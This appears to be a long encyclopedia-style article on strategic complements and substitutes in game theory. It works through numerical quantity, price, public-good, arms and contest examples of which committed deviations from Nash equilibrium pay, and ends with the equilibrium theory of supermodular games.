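# Strategic complements and strategic substitutes: which deviations from Nash equilibrium pay

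## What are strategic complements and strategic substitutes?

In game theory, players' actions are strategic complements when more by one player makes the others want to do more, and strategic substitutes when it makes them want to do less. Prices at two petrol stations on the same road are a typical case of complements, because when one station raises its price, the other keeps more customers and can profitably charge more too. Output from two mines selling the same ore is a typical case of substitutes, because extra digging by one lowers the ore price and gives the other less reason to dig. Economists use the distinction mainly to work out what happens when a player leaves an equilibrium and the others see it and respond. Whether the player gains by leaving depends on which way the others respond and whether that response helps or hurts the player.

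### Payoffs, best replies, equilibrium and externalities

A game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own, and a payoff is the number that measures that result. In a standard example from UEN's textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, two players each choose Cooperate or Deviate. If both cooperate, each gets $4. If both deviate, each gets $2. If only one deviates, that player gets $6 and the other gets $1.

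A player's best reply is the action that gives them the highest payoff given the other players' actions. Here, Deviate is the best reply to either action, because it earns $6 instead of $4 against a player who cooperates and $2 instead of $1 against a player who deviates. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each is a best reply to the others. The only one in this game is for both players to deviate, which earns them $2 each, although they would each earn $4 if both cooperated.

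An externality is the effect of one player's action on another's payoff. A player who switches from Deviate to Cooperate raises the other's payoff by $3 or $4, depending on what the other is doing, so cooperation has a positive externality. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives the example of farmers in south-east Asia who share irrigation works. A farmer who contributes to maintenance helps the whole community, including farmers who contribute nothing. In CORE Econ's example of a negative externality, each person who drives to work alone adds to traffic congestion for everyone else.

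In the dollar game, player 1's best reply is the same whatever player 2 does, so player 2 can help or hurt player 1 but can't influence player 1's choice. Strategic complements and substitutes arise in games where a player's best reply depends on what the other player does. They are easiest to see when an action is a number, such as a price or an output.

### The cross-derivative test

Let π1(x1, x2) be player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses x1 and player 2 chooses x2. The marginal payoff, ∂π1/∂x1, is player 1's gain per unit from a slight increase in x1. The cross-derivative, ∂²π1/∂x1∂x2, measures how that marginal payoff changes when x2 increases slightly. Actions are strategic complements for player 1 if the cross-derivative is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*,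 use this definition and add that best replies therefore slope upward for complements and downward for substitutes.

The link to the slope takes two lines. Let B(x2) be player 1's best reply to x2. At a best reply the marginal payoff is zero, since otherwise a small change in x1 would pay:

∂π1/∂x1 (B(x2), x2) = 0

This first-order condition holds for every x2, so its left side does not change as x2 changes. But x2 enters it in two places, directly and through B. Differentiating with respect to x2 gives

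π11 · B′(x2) + π12 = 0, and so B′(x2) = −π12 / π11

where π12 is the cross-derivative and π11 is the second derivative of the payoff in player 1's own action. At a strict maximum the payoff curve bends downward, which makes π11 negative. The slope B′ then has the same sign as π12. The formula also gives the size of the response: it is large when the cross-effect is large compared with the curvature of the player's own payoff.

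The argument assumes that the best reply lies inside the range of possible actions. A factory already at full capacity may not respond at all. It also concerns one point at a time, and in some games the sign changes along the way. (Supermodular games, the general form of strategic complements, rest on a version of the definition that needs no derivatives.)

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) introduced the two terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a study of firms whose actions in one market change their costs in another. Yale's Cowles Foundation issued it as a working paper in August 1983, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 1985. Later writers, including Neary (2026) in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, date the terms to 1985. The original definition depends on whether more "aggressive" play, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, raises or lowers rivals'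 marginal profitability. A price cut therefore counts as an increase in the action. This doesn't change the classification, because the sign is reversed for both firms and the two reversals cancel in the cross-derivative.

### A quantity game and a price game

Two small games with exact numbers will serve throughout.

In the quantity game, which economists call Cournot competition, two firms produce the same good at no cost. They choose outputs x1 and x2, and the market price is 1 − x1 − x2. Firm 1's profit is x1(1 − x1 − x2). Its marginal profit is 1 − 2x1 − x2, and setting that to zero gives the best reply (1 − x2)/2. The cross-derivative of its profit is −1 and the own second derivative is −2, so the best reply has slope −1/2. Firm 1 cuts its output by half a unit for each unit that firm 2 adds, so outputs are strategic substitutes. The two best replies meet where each firm produces 1/3,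 the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. If each firm produced 1/4 instead, each would earn 1/8.

In the price game, or Bertrand competition with differentiated goods, each firm sets a price and sells whatever buyers then want. *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) uses a version in which firm 1 sells 20 − x1 + 0.8x2 units at price x1, again with no costs. Firm 1 loses one unit of demand for each dollar added to its own price and gains 0.8 of a unit for each dollar added to its rival's. Its profit is x1(20 − x1 + 0.8x2), its marginal profit is 20 − 2x1 + 0.8x2, and its best reply is 10 + 0.4x2. The cross-derivative is now +0.8 and the slope of the best reply is +0.4, so prices are strategic complements. In equilibrium each firm charges 16.67 and earns 277.8 (Berman and Heller round these to 17 and 277). If both charged 50, the best common price, each would earn 500.

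The slopes differ because of how a rival's move changes the profit a firm makes from raising its own output or price slightly. If firm 2 raises its output from 1/3 to 0.4, the market price falls, firm 1's last units now reduce its profit, and its best reply drops from 1/3 to 0.3. If firm 2 raises its price from 16.67 to 20, firm 1 has more customers to pay any increase in its own price, and its best reply rises from 16.67 to 18.

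### The externality has its own sign

The two games also differ in their externalities. A rival's extra output lowers firm 1's profit, while a rival's higher price raises it. Quantity competition thus combines strategic substitutes with a negative externality, and price competition combines strategic complements with a positive one. The slope and the externality are separate properties, though someone who knows only these two games could easily confuse them.

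In *The elementary economics of social dilemmas*, Eaton (2004) studied games like the dollar game, but in which players choose from a continuous scale. Sorting such games by both signs gives four types. Following Eaton, Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010) give an example of each in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*. Their terms for the sign of the externality, "plain complements" and "plain substitutes", come from a 2002 paper by Eaton and Eswaran.

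| | Strategic substitutes (best replies slope down) | Strategic complements (best replies slope up) |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative externality** (both gain if both do a little less) | Quantity competition | Arms spending by enemy countries |
| **Positive externality** (both gain if both do a little more) | Private gifts to a public good | Price competition between makers of substitute goods |

Gifts to a public good show that one of the two signs does not determine the other. Suppose two neighbours give x1 and x2 to a park. Each values total gifts G at G − G²/2, and a gift of x1 costs the giver x1²/2. Neighbour 1's marginal payoff is 1 − G − x1, or 1 − 2x1 − x2, so the best reply is (1 − x2)/2 and each gives 1/3 in equilibrium, as in the quantity game. But at that equilibrium, a small increase in one neighbour's gift raises the other's payoff at a rate of 1/3, while in the quantity game a small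 increase in one firm's output lowers the other's profit at the same rate. The neighbours' combined payoff is highest when each gives 2/5, more than in equilibrium, while the firms' combined profit is highest when each cuts output to 1/4.

The two payoffs differ only by the term x2 − x2²/2, which player 1 cannot influence. Adding a term that depends only on x2, whatever its size or sign, never changes player 1's best response.

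For the arms cell, suppose each of two enemy countries wants a lead of one unit over the other. Country 1 has x1 units of arms and its enemy has x2. Country 1 loses half the square of any shortfall from the lead it wants, and its arms cost it x1²/2, so its payoff is −(1 + x2 − x1)²/2 − x1²/2. Its best reply is (1 + x2)/2, which slopes upward because another unit is worth more to it when its enemy has more arms. In equilibrium both countries hold one unit, neither has a lead, and each has a payoff of −1. If neither had any arms, each would have a payoff of −1/2.

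Potters and Suetens class conspicuous consumption as a strategic complement, and patent races and the use of common-pool resources as strategic substitutes. Effort in a team can be either, depending on whether the members' skills complement or replace one another. Potters and Suetens also point out that a game with strategic complements or substitutes must have an externality, at least locally, because a rival's action cannot change a player's marginal payoff without changing the payoff itself. But a game can have externalities without strategic complements or substitutes, as in the dollar game, where the externalities are large but a player's best reply never changes.

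The signs of the externality and of the best-reply slope both depend on the direction in which actions are measured. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) analyses the same quantity game with each firm choosing unused capacity, which is one minus its output. The equilibrium is then 2/3 each. A rival's higher action now raises a firm's payoff, so the externality is positive, but the slope is still −1/2. Reversing only one firm's scale does change the sign of the slope. If firm 1 chooses output x1 and firm 2 chooses unused capacity s2, the best replies are s2/2 and (1 + x1)/2. Both slope upward, so the game of substitutes becomes a game of complements. Neary shows that reversing some players' scales has this effect in larger groups only when the players divide into two camps and each player's incentives depend only on the opposite camp, which is not the case for three firms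 in one market. The table follows the usual practice of measuring all players' actions on the same natural scale.

### Substitute goods are not strategic substitutes

Two goods are substitutes when a rise in the price of one increases demand for the other, as with butter and margarine. Strategic substitutes are instead defined by how sellers' actions affect each other's marginal profits. In the price game, for example, the goods are substitutes but the prices are strategic complements. *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019) likewise assumes that the goods are substitutes, while the firms' outputs or prices may be either strategic substitutes or strategic complements.

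Complementary goods reverse the pattern. Berman and Heller's example is two shops, one selling kitchen appliances and the other cooking ingredients. If the 0.8 in the price game becomes −0.8, each shop's higher price drives customers away from both. The best reply is then 10 − 0.4x2, so the prices are strategic substitutes, and the externality is negative. This puts the price game in the same cell as quantity competition. Singh and Vives found that the match is exact. *A Bertrand duopoly game with differentiated products reconsidered* (2023) summarises their result that quantity competition with substitute goods is the dual, or mirror image, of price competition with complementary goods, and that price competition with substitute goods is the dual of quantity competition with complementary goods.

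### Quantities and prices with unusual slopes

Whether quantities are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements depends on the shape of demand. Bulow and colleagues stressed that either kind of strategic interaction can occur under both quantity and price competition.

When firms choose quantities, the cross-derivative of firm 1's profit is P′ + x1·P″, where P is the market price as a function of total output and x1 is firm 1's output. P′ is negative because a rival's extra unit lowers the price firm 1 gets for its next unit. If demand is linear, P″ is zero and nothing offsets this effect. If the demand curve flattens as output grows, P″ is positive. The rival's extra unit then moves the market to a flatter stretch of the curve, where firm 1's next unit lowers the price of everything it already sells by less. If firm 1's sales are large, this second effect can outweigh the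 first.

The standard example of a best reply that rises and then falls comes from constant-elasticity demand, in which a one per cent change in price always changes sales by the same percentage. In its simplest form, which Puu studied, the price is 1/(x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are the two firms' outputs. If firm 1 has unit cost c1, its best reply is √(x2/c1) − x2. With c1 = 1, this rises from 0.22 to 0.25 as firm 2's output goes from 0.1 to 0.25, then falls to 0.21 when firm 2 produces 0.5. If the firms have equal costs, the equilibrium is at the top of the hump, where the slope is zero. If firm 2's unit cost is 2 instead, the equilibrium outputs are 2/9 for firm 1 and 1/9 for firm 2. At that equilibrium, firm 1's best reply has a slope of +1/2 and firm 2's has a slope of −1/4, so the outputs are strategic complements for the low-cost firm and strategic substitutes for the high-cost firm.

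Bulow and colleagues list quantity competition with constant-elasticity demand as a case of strategic complements, but this is true only for some market shares. With demand elasticity ε, the cross-derivative is positive when the firm's market share exceeds ε/(1 + ε). Two equal firms each have half the market, so their outputs are strategic complements if ε is below one and strategic substitutes if it is above one. A contest in which a player's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total effort has the same structure as the game with price 1/(x1 + x2). Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann, citing Dixit's 1987 work, note that efforts in such a contest are strategic complements for the favourite and strategic substitutes for the underdog.

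Prices are not always strategic complements. When a rival raises its price, firm 1 gains customers, which favours a higher price. But if those customers are bargain hunters who would leave if firm 1 raised its price too, firm 1's demand also becomes more sensitive to its own price, and its best reply may be a lower price. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) call price competition between substitute goods a classic case of strategic complements, but warn that not every such game qualifies. They also cite a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturing in which Amiti and colleagues found strong strategic complementarity in the prices of large firms and none in those of small firms.

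## How can leaving a best reply pay, and in which direction?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. In the quantity game each firm produces 1/3 and earns 0.111, and a firm that raises its output to 0.40 earns only 0.107 if its rival still produces 1/3. But the rival's best reply to 0.40 is to produce 0.30. If it does, the price rises from 0.267 to 0.30 and the first firm earns 0.120, more than in equilibrium. This is consistent with the definition of equilibrium, which covers only changes that the other players don't respond to.

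This works only if the first firm stays at 0.40. Once the rival produces 0.30, the first firm's best reply is 0.35, which would earn it 0.1225. A rival that expected this reduction would not cut its output as far as 0.30. If the two firms kept adjusting to each other, both outputs would return to 1/3. A committed deviation is a departure from the Nash action that the player sticks to and that the others observe and reply to.

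### The direct effect and the strategic effect

Let B2(x1) be player 2's best reply to x1. If player 1 commits to x1 and player 2 replies, player 1's payoff is

V1(x1) = π1(x1, B2(x1))

Player 1's action enters this expression twice, once as its own action and once through player 2's reply. A small increase in x1 therefore changes the payoff at the rate

V1′(x1) = ∂π1/∂x1 + ∂π1/∂x2 · B2′(x1)

The first term is the direct effect, the change in player 1's payoff with player 2's action held fixed. The second is the strategic effect, which comes through player 2's reply. It is the externality on player 1 multiplied by the slope of player 2's best reply.

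At a Nash equilibrium inside the range of possible actions, the direct effect of a small change is zero, because player 1 is at the top of its own payoff curve. Only the strategic effect remains:

V1′(x1*) = ∂π1/∂x2 · B2′(x1*)

The profitable direction depends only on the sign of this product. Player 1 gains from a slightly higher action if the externality on player 1 and the slope of player 2's best reply have the same sign, and from a slightly lower action if their signs differ. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann derive the rule in this way, and Sloev and Lianos (2026) use the same product in *Moral Geometry*.

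The direct effect is zero only to first order. Any step away from the top of the curve causes a direct loss that grows with the square of the step, while the strategic effect grows roughly in proportion to the step. In the quantity game, a firm that raises its output by h above 1/3 loses h² directly and gains h/6 + h²/2 through its rival's reply. For the move to 0.40, h is 1/15, so the direct loss is 0.0044 and the strategic gain is 0.0133. Halving h would cut the loss to a quarter of its size, but the gain only to a little under half. A small enough step in the right direction therefore always pays, provided that the product is not zero.

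Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, use this difference in size to prove a general result. They study players whose aims differ slightly from their actual payoffs, for example because they care a little about the rival. In almost every game with continuous actions, some degree of almost any such distortion raises the player's actual payoff if rivals can observe it. A slight change in the payoff functions is enough to remove any exception.

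### The same calculation with prices

At the Nash equilibrium of the price game, each firm charges $16.67 and earns $277.80. The externality is positive because each dollar firm 2 adds to its price brings firm 1 another 0.8 customers at $16.67 each, which is worth $13.33. Firm 2's best reply has a slope of +0.4, so it raises its price by $0.40 for each dollar firm 1 adds. Multiplying 13.33 by 0.4 gives +5.33, and because this is positive, firm 1 should raise its price.

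Suppose firm 1 charges 18. If firm 2 stays at 16.67, firm 1 earns 276.0, which is 1.8 less than at equilibrium. But firm 2's best reply to 18 is 17.2. That increase of 53 cents sends customers back to firm 1 and raises its profit by 7.7, to 283.7.

A firm therefore gains from an increase in both games, but for different reasons. When it expands its output, its rival produces less, which helps the firm because the rival's output was hurting it. A price increase helps because the rival raises its price too, and the firm benefits from the rival's higher price.

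### What happens to the rival

Player 2's payoff after replying is π2(x1, B2(x1)). Its derivative with respect to x1 has two terms, but the term that involves the reply is zero because player 2 chooses the reply that maximises its own payoff. The derivative therefore equals ∂π2/∂x1, the externality of player 1's action on player 2. Replying well limits player 2's loss or adds to its gain, but does not change whether it loses or gains.

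Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann prove this without derivatives. If player 1's move helps player 2, player 2 would be better off even if it kept its Nash action, and its best reply is at least as good as that. If the move harms player 2, any action player 2 chooses earns less than the same action would have earned before the move, when no action earned more than its Nash action, so player 2 must be worse off. The argument works for large moves as well as small ones, as long as the externality keeps the same sign.

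In the quantity game, the rival cuts its output to 0.30, sells at a price of 0.30 and earns 0.09, down from 0.111. In the price game, the rival earns 295.8, up from 277.8. Its gain of 18.1 is about three times that of the firm that moved first, because the rival benefits from the other firm's higher price while raising its own by less.

Whether a profitable deviation helps or harms the rival depends on three signs. The signs of the externality on the deviator and of the slope of the rival's best reply determine which direction is profitable, and the sign of the externality on the rival determines whether a move in that direction helps or harms it. When the two externalities have the same sign, the effect on the rival depends only on the sign of the slope, so the profitable deviation helps the rival under strategic complements and harms it under strategic substitutes.

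### The four combinations of signs

In the public-good game, each neighbour gives 1/3 to the park in equilibrium and has a payoff of 0.389. Each gains when the other gives more, and the best reply to a smaller gift is a larger one, so a neighbour can gain by committing to give less. If one commits to 1/4, the other raises its gift to 0.375, and the first neighbour's payoff rises to 0.398.

In the arms game, each country holds one unit at equilibrium and has a payoff of −1. The enemy's arms harm a country and the enemy's best reply slopes up, so the country again gains by reducing its own arms. If it commits to 0.8 units, its enemy cuts to 0.9.

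| Game and deviation | Externality × rival's slope | Deviator's payoff in equilibrium | If the rival stays put | If the rival replies | Rival's payoff after replying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity: output from 1/3 to 0.40 | (−1/3) × (−1/2) = +1/6 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.090 (loses) |
| Price: from 16.67 to 18 | (+13.33) × (+0.4) = +5.33 | 277.8 | 276.0 | 283.7 | 295.8 (gains) |
| Public good: gift from 1/3 to 1/4 | (+1/3) × (−1/2) = −1/6 | 0.389 | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.359 (loses) |
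| Arms: from 1 unit to 0.8 | (−1) × (+1/2) = −1/2 | −1 | −1.04 | −0.925 | −0.81 (gains) |

The quantity game and the public-good game have identical best replies, because their payoffs differ only in a term that depends on the rival's action alone. But that term reverses the sign of the externality, so a player should commit in opposite directions in the two games.

The same type of action, such as setting a price, can also fall under different cases. In the price game with complementary goods, each shop charges 7.14 in equilibrium and earns 51.0. The externality and the slope are both negative, so their product is still positive. If one shop raises its price to 8, the other cuts its price to 6.80, and the first earns 52.5. Committing to a higher price is therefore profitable whether the goods are substitutes or complements, but with complements the other shop's profit falls to 46.2.

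Bulow and colleagues found that the strategic value of more aggressive play depends on whether rivals' actions are strategic substitutes or complements. The table fits that finding. In the quantity game, a firm earns more by raising output because its rival responds by cutting output. In the price game, a lower price would provoke a price cut in return, and a firm earns more by raising its price.

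### Cooperating alone

When both externalities have the same sign, the players can usually do better than the Nash equilibrium by moving together, and one player may consider starting alone. Potters and Suetens point out that if the rival best-replies, a firm that does so gains in a price game and loses in a quantity game. Suppose a firm in the quantity game cuts its output to 1/4, the level that would maximise joint profit if both firms chose it. If the rival stayed at 1/3, the firm would earn 0.104. But the rival expands to 0.375, so the firm earns 0.094 and the rival earns 0.141. The rival's reply adds to the firm's loss from cooperating, whereas in the price game it more than offsets that loss.

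Sloev and Lianos study a player who can depart from its best reply only in the cooperative direction. This "Kantian" player judges a change in its action by what would happen if both players changed their actions in the same proportion. Its opponent is an ordinary player who best-replies. Before play, the Kantian player publicly chooses the scale on which it measures proportions, which determines how far it moves from the Nash action but not the direction. With strategic substitutes, it can get arbitrarily close to the Nash payoff but cannot exceed it. With strategic complements, it can get the highest payoff that any committed deviation would bring.

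### Whose slope matters

In the four games of the table both players' best replies have the same slope, so it doesn't matter whose slope one uses. In unequal contests the slopes differ. One example is the earlier game with price 1/(x1 + x2) and unit costs of 1 and 2, read as a contest for a prize worth 1. The low-cost player is the favourite and wins two times in three. At the equilibrium, its best reply slopes up (+1/2) and the underdog's slopes down (−1/4). Each player's effort harms the other.

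Whether the favourite should commit to more or less effort depends on the slope of the underdog's best reply. That slope is negative, and the underdog's effort also lowers the favourite's payoff. The product of the two effects is positive, so the favourite should commit to more effort. If it raises its effort from 0.222 to 0.30, the underdog cuts back from 0.111 to 0.087. The favourite's expected payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.475, and the underdog's falls from 0.111 to 0.051.

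The favourite's best reply slopes up, so the underdog gains by committing to less effort. If the underdog lowers its effort to 0.08, the favourite cuts its own from 0.222 to 0.203. The underdog's payoff rises to 0.123 and the favourite's to 0.514. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that in unequal two-player contests in general, the favourite commits to more effort than in the Nash equilibrium and the underdog to less.

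A player who used the slope of its own best reply to decide which way to deviate would move the wrong way in this contest. The favourite would reduce its effort, and the underdog would increase its own.

### Externalities of opposite sign

If player 1's action helps player 2 but player 2's action harms player 1, the profitable deviation has the opposite effect on player 2 from when both externalities have the same sign. It harms player 2 if player 2's best reply slopes up and helps player 2 if it slopes down.

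Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann take an example from Singh and Vives in which firm 1 promises its customers a price and sells as much as they want, while firm 2 promises a quantity and accepts whatever price sells it. Suppose demand is the same as in the price game. If firm 1 raises its price, it helps firm 2 by sending it customers. But firm 2 harms firm 1 when it raises its quantity, because it must charge less to sell more.

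Firm 2's best-reply quantity is 10 plus 0.4 times firm 1's price, so it rises with that price. Firm 1's best-reply price is 50 minus 1.11 times firm 2's quantity, so it falls as that quantity rises. In equilibrium, firm 1 charges 26.92 and earns 260.9, and firm 2 sells 20.77 units and earns 431.4.

Firm 2's quantity has a negative externality on firm 1, and firm 2's reply slopes upward, so firm 1 gains by lowering its price. If firm 1 commits to a price of 25, firm 2 cuts its quantity to 20, which raises firm 1's profit to 275 and lowers firm 2's to 400. Firm 1's price has a positive externality on firm 2, and firm 1's reply slopes downward, so firm 2 gains by lowering its quantity. If firm 2 commits to 20 units instead, firm 1 raises its price to 27.78, and profits rise to 277.8 for firm 1 and 444.4 for firm 2.

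### Reversing the scale of one player's actions

Relabeling actions can turn complements into substitutes and vice versa, which seems troubling if the profitable move depends on which they are. Neary shows how easily this happens when two players each have a low action and a high action. The actions are complements if player 1 gains more from switching to its high action when player 2 plays high than when player 2 plays low, and substitutes if it gains less. Swapping the names of player 1's actions turns each gain into a loss of the same size. Swapping the names of player 2's actions exchanges the two gains. Either swap alone reverses the comparison, and doing both restores it.

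The rule must imply the same real action before and after such a swap, and it does. In the quantity game, if firm 1 chooses output and firm 2 chooses unused capacity, s2, the externality on firm 1 changes from −1/3 to +1/3, and the slope of firm 2's best reply changes from −1/2 to +1/2. The product is still +1/6, so firm 1 should still raise its output. If it produces 0.40, firm 2 leaves 0.70 unused and produces 0.30, as before.

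The externality of firm 1's output on firm 2 is still −1/3, but firm 1's best reply now slopes up in s2, because a higher s2 means a lower output for firm 2. The product therefore changes from +1/6 to −1/6, so firm 2 should lower its unused capacity, which means raising its output, as before.

Reversing one player's scale also leaves the outcome for the rival unchanged, because it always flips two of the three signs that determine that outcome, so their product stays the same. After the reversal, the quantity game has strategic complements, but its externalities have opposite signs and the profitable deviation still harms the rival. The claim that deviations under complements help the rival therefore holds only when both externalities have the same sign.

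The effects of changing units cancel in the same way. If firm 2 measures its output in thousands of tonnes instead of tonnes, the externality per unit becomes a thousand times larger and the slope of its best reply a thousand times smaller. Reversing one scale changes the sign of both slopes, so a game in which one best reply slopes up and the other down, like the unequal contest, stays mixed under any reversal.

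### How far a deviation pays

The sign rule gives the profitable direction for a small step, but as the step grows, the direct loss eventually outweighs the strategic gain. In the quantity game, adding h to the equilibrium output changes the firm's profit by h/6 − h²/2, which is positive until h reaches 1/3. Profit peaks at an output of 1/2 and returns to its equilibrium level of 1/9 at an output of 2/3, beyond which the firm earns less than if it had not deviated. In the price game, the gain lasts until the price reaches about 24.5.

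*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) contains another price game of this kind. In equilibrium, each firm charges a constant price t and earns t/2. A firm that charges s against a rival that best-replies earns s(1.5t − 0.5s)/(2t), for prices up to 3t. This profit is highest at s = 1.5t, where the firm earns 9t/16. At 2t it earns the equilibrium profit of t/2 again, and at 3t it earns nothing.

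A player can thus deviate in the right direction but go too far and earn less than in equilibrium. In one price game that Sloev and Lianos analyse, each firm charges 6.67 in equilibrium and earns 44.4. A Kantian firm that measures proportions on the ordinary price scale charges 8.57. Its rival raises its price too, but a higher price earns the Kantian firm more than 44.4 only if it stays below about 7.62. At 8.57, the firm earns 42.9.

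Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann assume that V1 is concave to conclude that the best deviation lies on the side the rule indicates. If V1 had a second peak, a small step up might raise V1, but a large step down could raise it more.

### More than two players

With several rivals, player 1 adds up the strategic effects through each one. Because the rivals also respond to one another, player 1 must use the slopes of their final replies, after all of them have adjusted.

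With three firms in the quantity game, each produces 1/4 in equilibrium. If one firm raises its output slightly, each rival would cut its own by half that amount if the other rival's output stayed fixed. But each rival's cut gives the other a reason to produce more, so in the end each cuts by only a third of the original increase. Both rivals still produce less here, but this need not hold in every game. A rival that barely competes with the deviator but competes fiercely with the other rival may expand when that other rival cuts back. Berman and Heller rule out such reversals by assumption when actions are strategic substitutes and there are more than two players. They need no such assumption under strategic complements, because each rival's adjustment pushes the others further in the same direction.

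### Flat replies and corners

If the rival's best reply is flat at the equilibrium, the strategic effect of a small step is also zero. In the dollar game of Cooperate and Deviate, each player's best reply is always Deviate, so a player who commits to Cooperate doesn't change the other player's choice and gets $1 instead of $2.

A reply may also be flat at a single point. In a contest between two equal players with unit costs of one, each exerts 1/4 in equilibrium, where the best reply is at its maximum. If one player commits to slightly more or less effort, the other reduces its effort a little, which helps the first. But this benefit, like the direct loss, is proportional to the square of the step, and here it is half as large as the loss. Committing to 0.30 gives a payoff of 0.248 and committing to 0.20 gives 0.247, both below the equilibrium payoff of 0.25. In a game where the reply curved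 more sharply, a step in either direction could raise the player's payoff.

The flat best reply depends on having just two equal contestants. Dixit found that with many players, any player will commit to extra effort as long as no rival is more likely than not to win. With three equal contestants, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each is an underdog against the other two combined and its best reply slopes down.

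Best replies also stop moving when a player reaches a limit. Heller and Winter prove that with strategic complements, a higher action by one player always raises the other's best reply unless that reply is stuck at the lowest or highest available action. Such a limit can make a large deviation profitable even when small ones are not. Suppose firm 2 in the quantity game has a capacity of 0.30. In equilibrium it produces at capacity, and firm 1 produces 0.35 and earns 0.1225. Firm 2 would like to produce more than 0.30, so it does not react when firm 1 expands a little, and firm 1's profit falls. Once firm 1's output passes 0.40, firm 2 begins to cut back. If firm 1 produces 0.50, firm 2 produces 0.25 and firm 1 earns 0.125, which is more than in equilibrium.

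A limit on the deviator's own action can keep it from the top of its payoff curve, where a small deviation has no direct effect on its payoff. Suppose the law in the price game sets a minimum price of 20 for firm 1 but none for its rival. Firm 1 charges 20, although its best reply to the rival's price of 18 would be 17.2 without the minimum. From there, a small price rise costs firm 1 $5.60 per dollar directly but brings in $6.40 through the rival's reply, so raising the price still pays. If the minimum were 22, the direct cost would be $8.96 per dollar and the strategic gain $7.04, so firm 1 would stay at the minimum even though the externality and the slope of the rival's best reply are both positive.

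## What do supermodular games guarantee that games of substitutes do not?

In a supermodular game, the general form of strategic complements, actions are ordered and a player gains more from raising its own action when others' actions are higher. Every such game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Its lowest and highest equilibria bound the outcomes of reasonable play and move in a predictable direction when conditions change. Two-player games of strategic substitutes share most of these properties, because reversing the order of one player's actions turns them into games of complements. Games of substitutes with three or more players may have none of them.

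### Ordered actions and increasing differences

Any two prices can be ranked, but actions with several parts cannot always be. If a shop chooses both its hours and its staff, 8 hours with 3 staff is neither higher nor lower than 10 hours with 2. The smallest choice at least as high as both is 10 hours with 3 staff, and the largest choice no higher than either is 8 hours with 2 staff. A lattice is a set that contains both of these bounds for every pair of its elements. If the shop's budget ruled out 10 hours with 3 staff, its choices would not form a lattice. A lattice is complete if it contains such bounds for every collection of its elements, as the set of all prices from 0 to 20 does, endpoints included.

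A payoff has increasing differences if the gain from switching to a higher action never shrinks when others raise theirs. In the price game, moving from 16 to 18 changes firm 1's profit by 1.6x2 − 28, so the firm loses 4 if its rival charges 15 and gains 4 if its rival charges 20. The definition uses no derivatives, so it also applies when firms can charge only whole dollars. For smooth payoffs, it means that the cross-derivative is never negative. When actions have several parts, a supermodular game also requires that raising one part of a player's own action never reduces the gain from raising another.

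The conditions for supermodularity must hold everywhere, whereas the cross-derivative test applies at one point. The quantity game with price 1/(x1 + x2) is not supermodular, because each firm's best reply rises and then falls as the other firm's quantity increases.

Single crossing is weaker than increasing differences. It requires only that if a higher action raises a player's payoff when others' actions are low, it still does so when they are high. Suppose that switching to a higher action changes a player's payoff by −1 when the rival's action is low, +3 when it is medium and +2 when it is high. The change falls from +3 to +2, so differences are not increasing, but its sign switches only once, from negative to positive, so single crossing holds. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, proved that single crossing, with a matching condition on actions that have several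 parts, is necessary and sufficient for optimal choices to rise with a parameter whatever range of choices is available. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, found that much weaker conditions are enough to compare just two cases, such as a monopolist and a social planner.

Vives and Vravosinos point out that two payoffs may each satisfy single crossing while their sum does not. Economists therefore often look for increasing differences instead, transforming the payoffs if necessary. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, take logarithms of profits in price competition. The transformed game is supermodular if each firm's customers become less price-sensitive, in percentage terms, when rivals charge more. Taking logarithms doesn't change any firm's ranking of outcomes, so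 the original and transformed games have the same equilibria.

### From rising best replies to a lowest and a highest equilibrium

Topkis's monotonicity theorem shows that, with increasing differences, a player's best reply does not fall when a rival's action rises. In the price game, 18 is firm 1's best reply when its rival charges 20, so 18 earns it at least as much as any lower price. If the rival charges more than 20, the advantage of 18 over each lower price is at least as large as before, so no lower price earns more. The best reply therefore stays at 18 or rises. When several actions tie for best, both the lowest and the highest of them rise or stay the same.

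Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists. By the theorem, every nondecreasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, a point that the function leaves unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of the players' best replies taken together.

The proof uses the set of all action profiles (lists with one action for each player) at which every player's best reply is at least as high as its current action. Let s be the least upper bound of this set. Best replies never fall as other players' actions rise, so the best replies to s are at least as high as the best replies to any profile in the set, and therefore at least as high as the profile itself. This makes the best replies to s an upper bound of the set, so they are at least as high as s, and s belongs to the set. Since best replies never fall, the profile of best replies to s belongs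 to the set too. But no profile in the set is higher than s, so s is its own best reply.

This is the highest equilibrium, because every equilibrium belongs to the collection. The same argument with the order reversed gives the lowest. Neither argument requires best replies to be continuous. The graph of a nondecreasing function from an interval to itself starts on or above the 45-degree line and ends on or below it. It would have to jump downward to get past the line without touching it, and a nondecreasing function has no downward jumps.

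According to Milgrom and Roberts, Topkis proved in 1979 that a lowest and a highest equilibrium exist when players choose from closed intervals, and gave a procedure for finding them. *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* (2024) credits Vives (1990) with beginning the study of the whole set of equilibria and Zhou (1994) with a general result on its structure. The set is a complete lattice. If one player does more in equilibrium A and another does more in equilibrium B, giving each player the higher of their two actions may not produce an equilibrium, but there is always a lowest equilibrium among those in which every player does at least as much as in both A and B.

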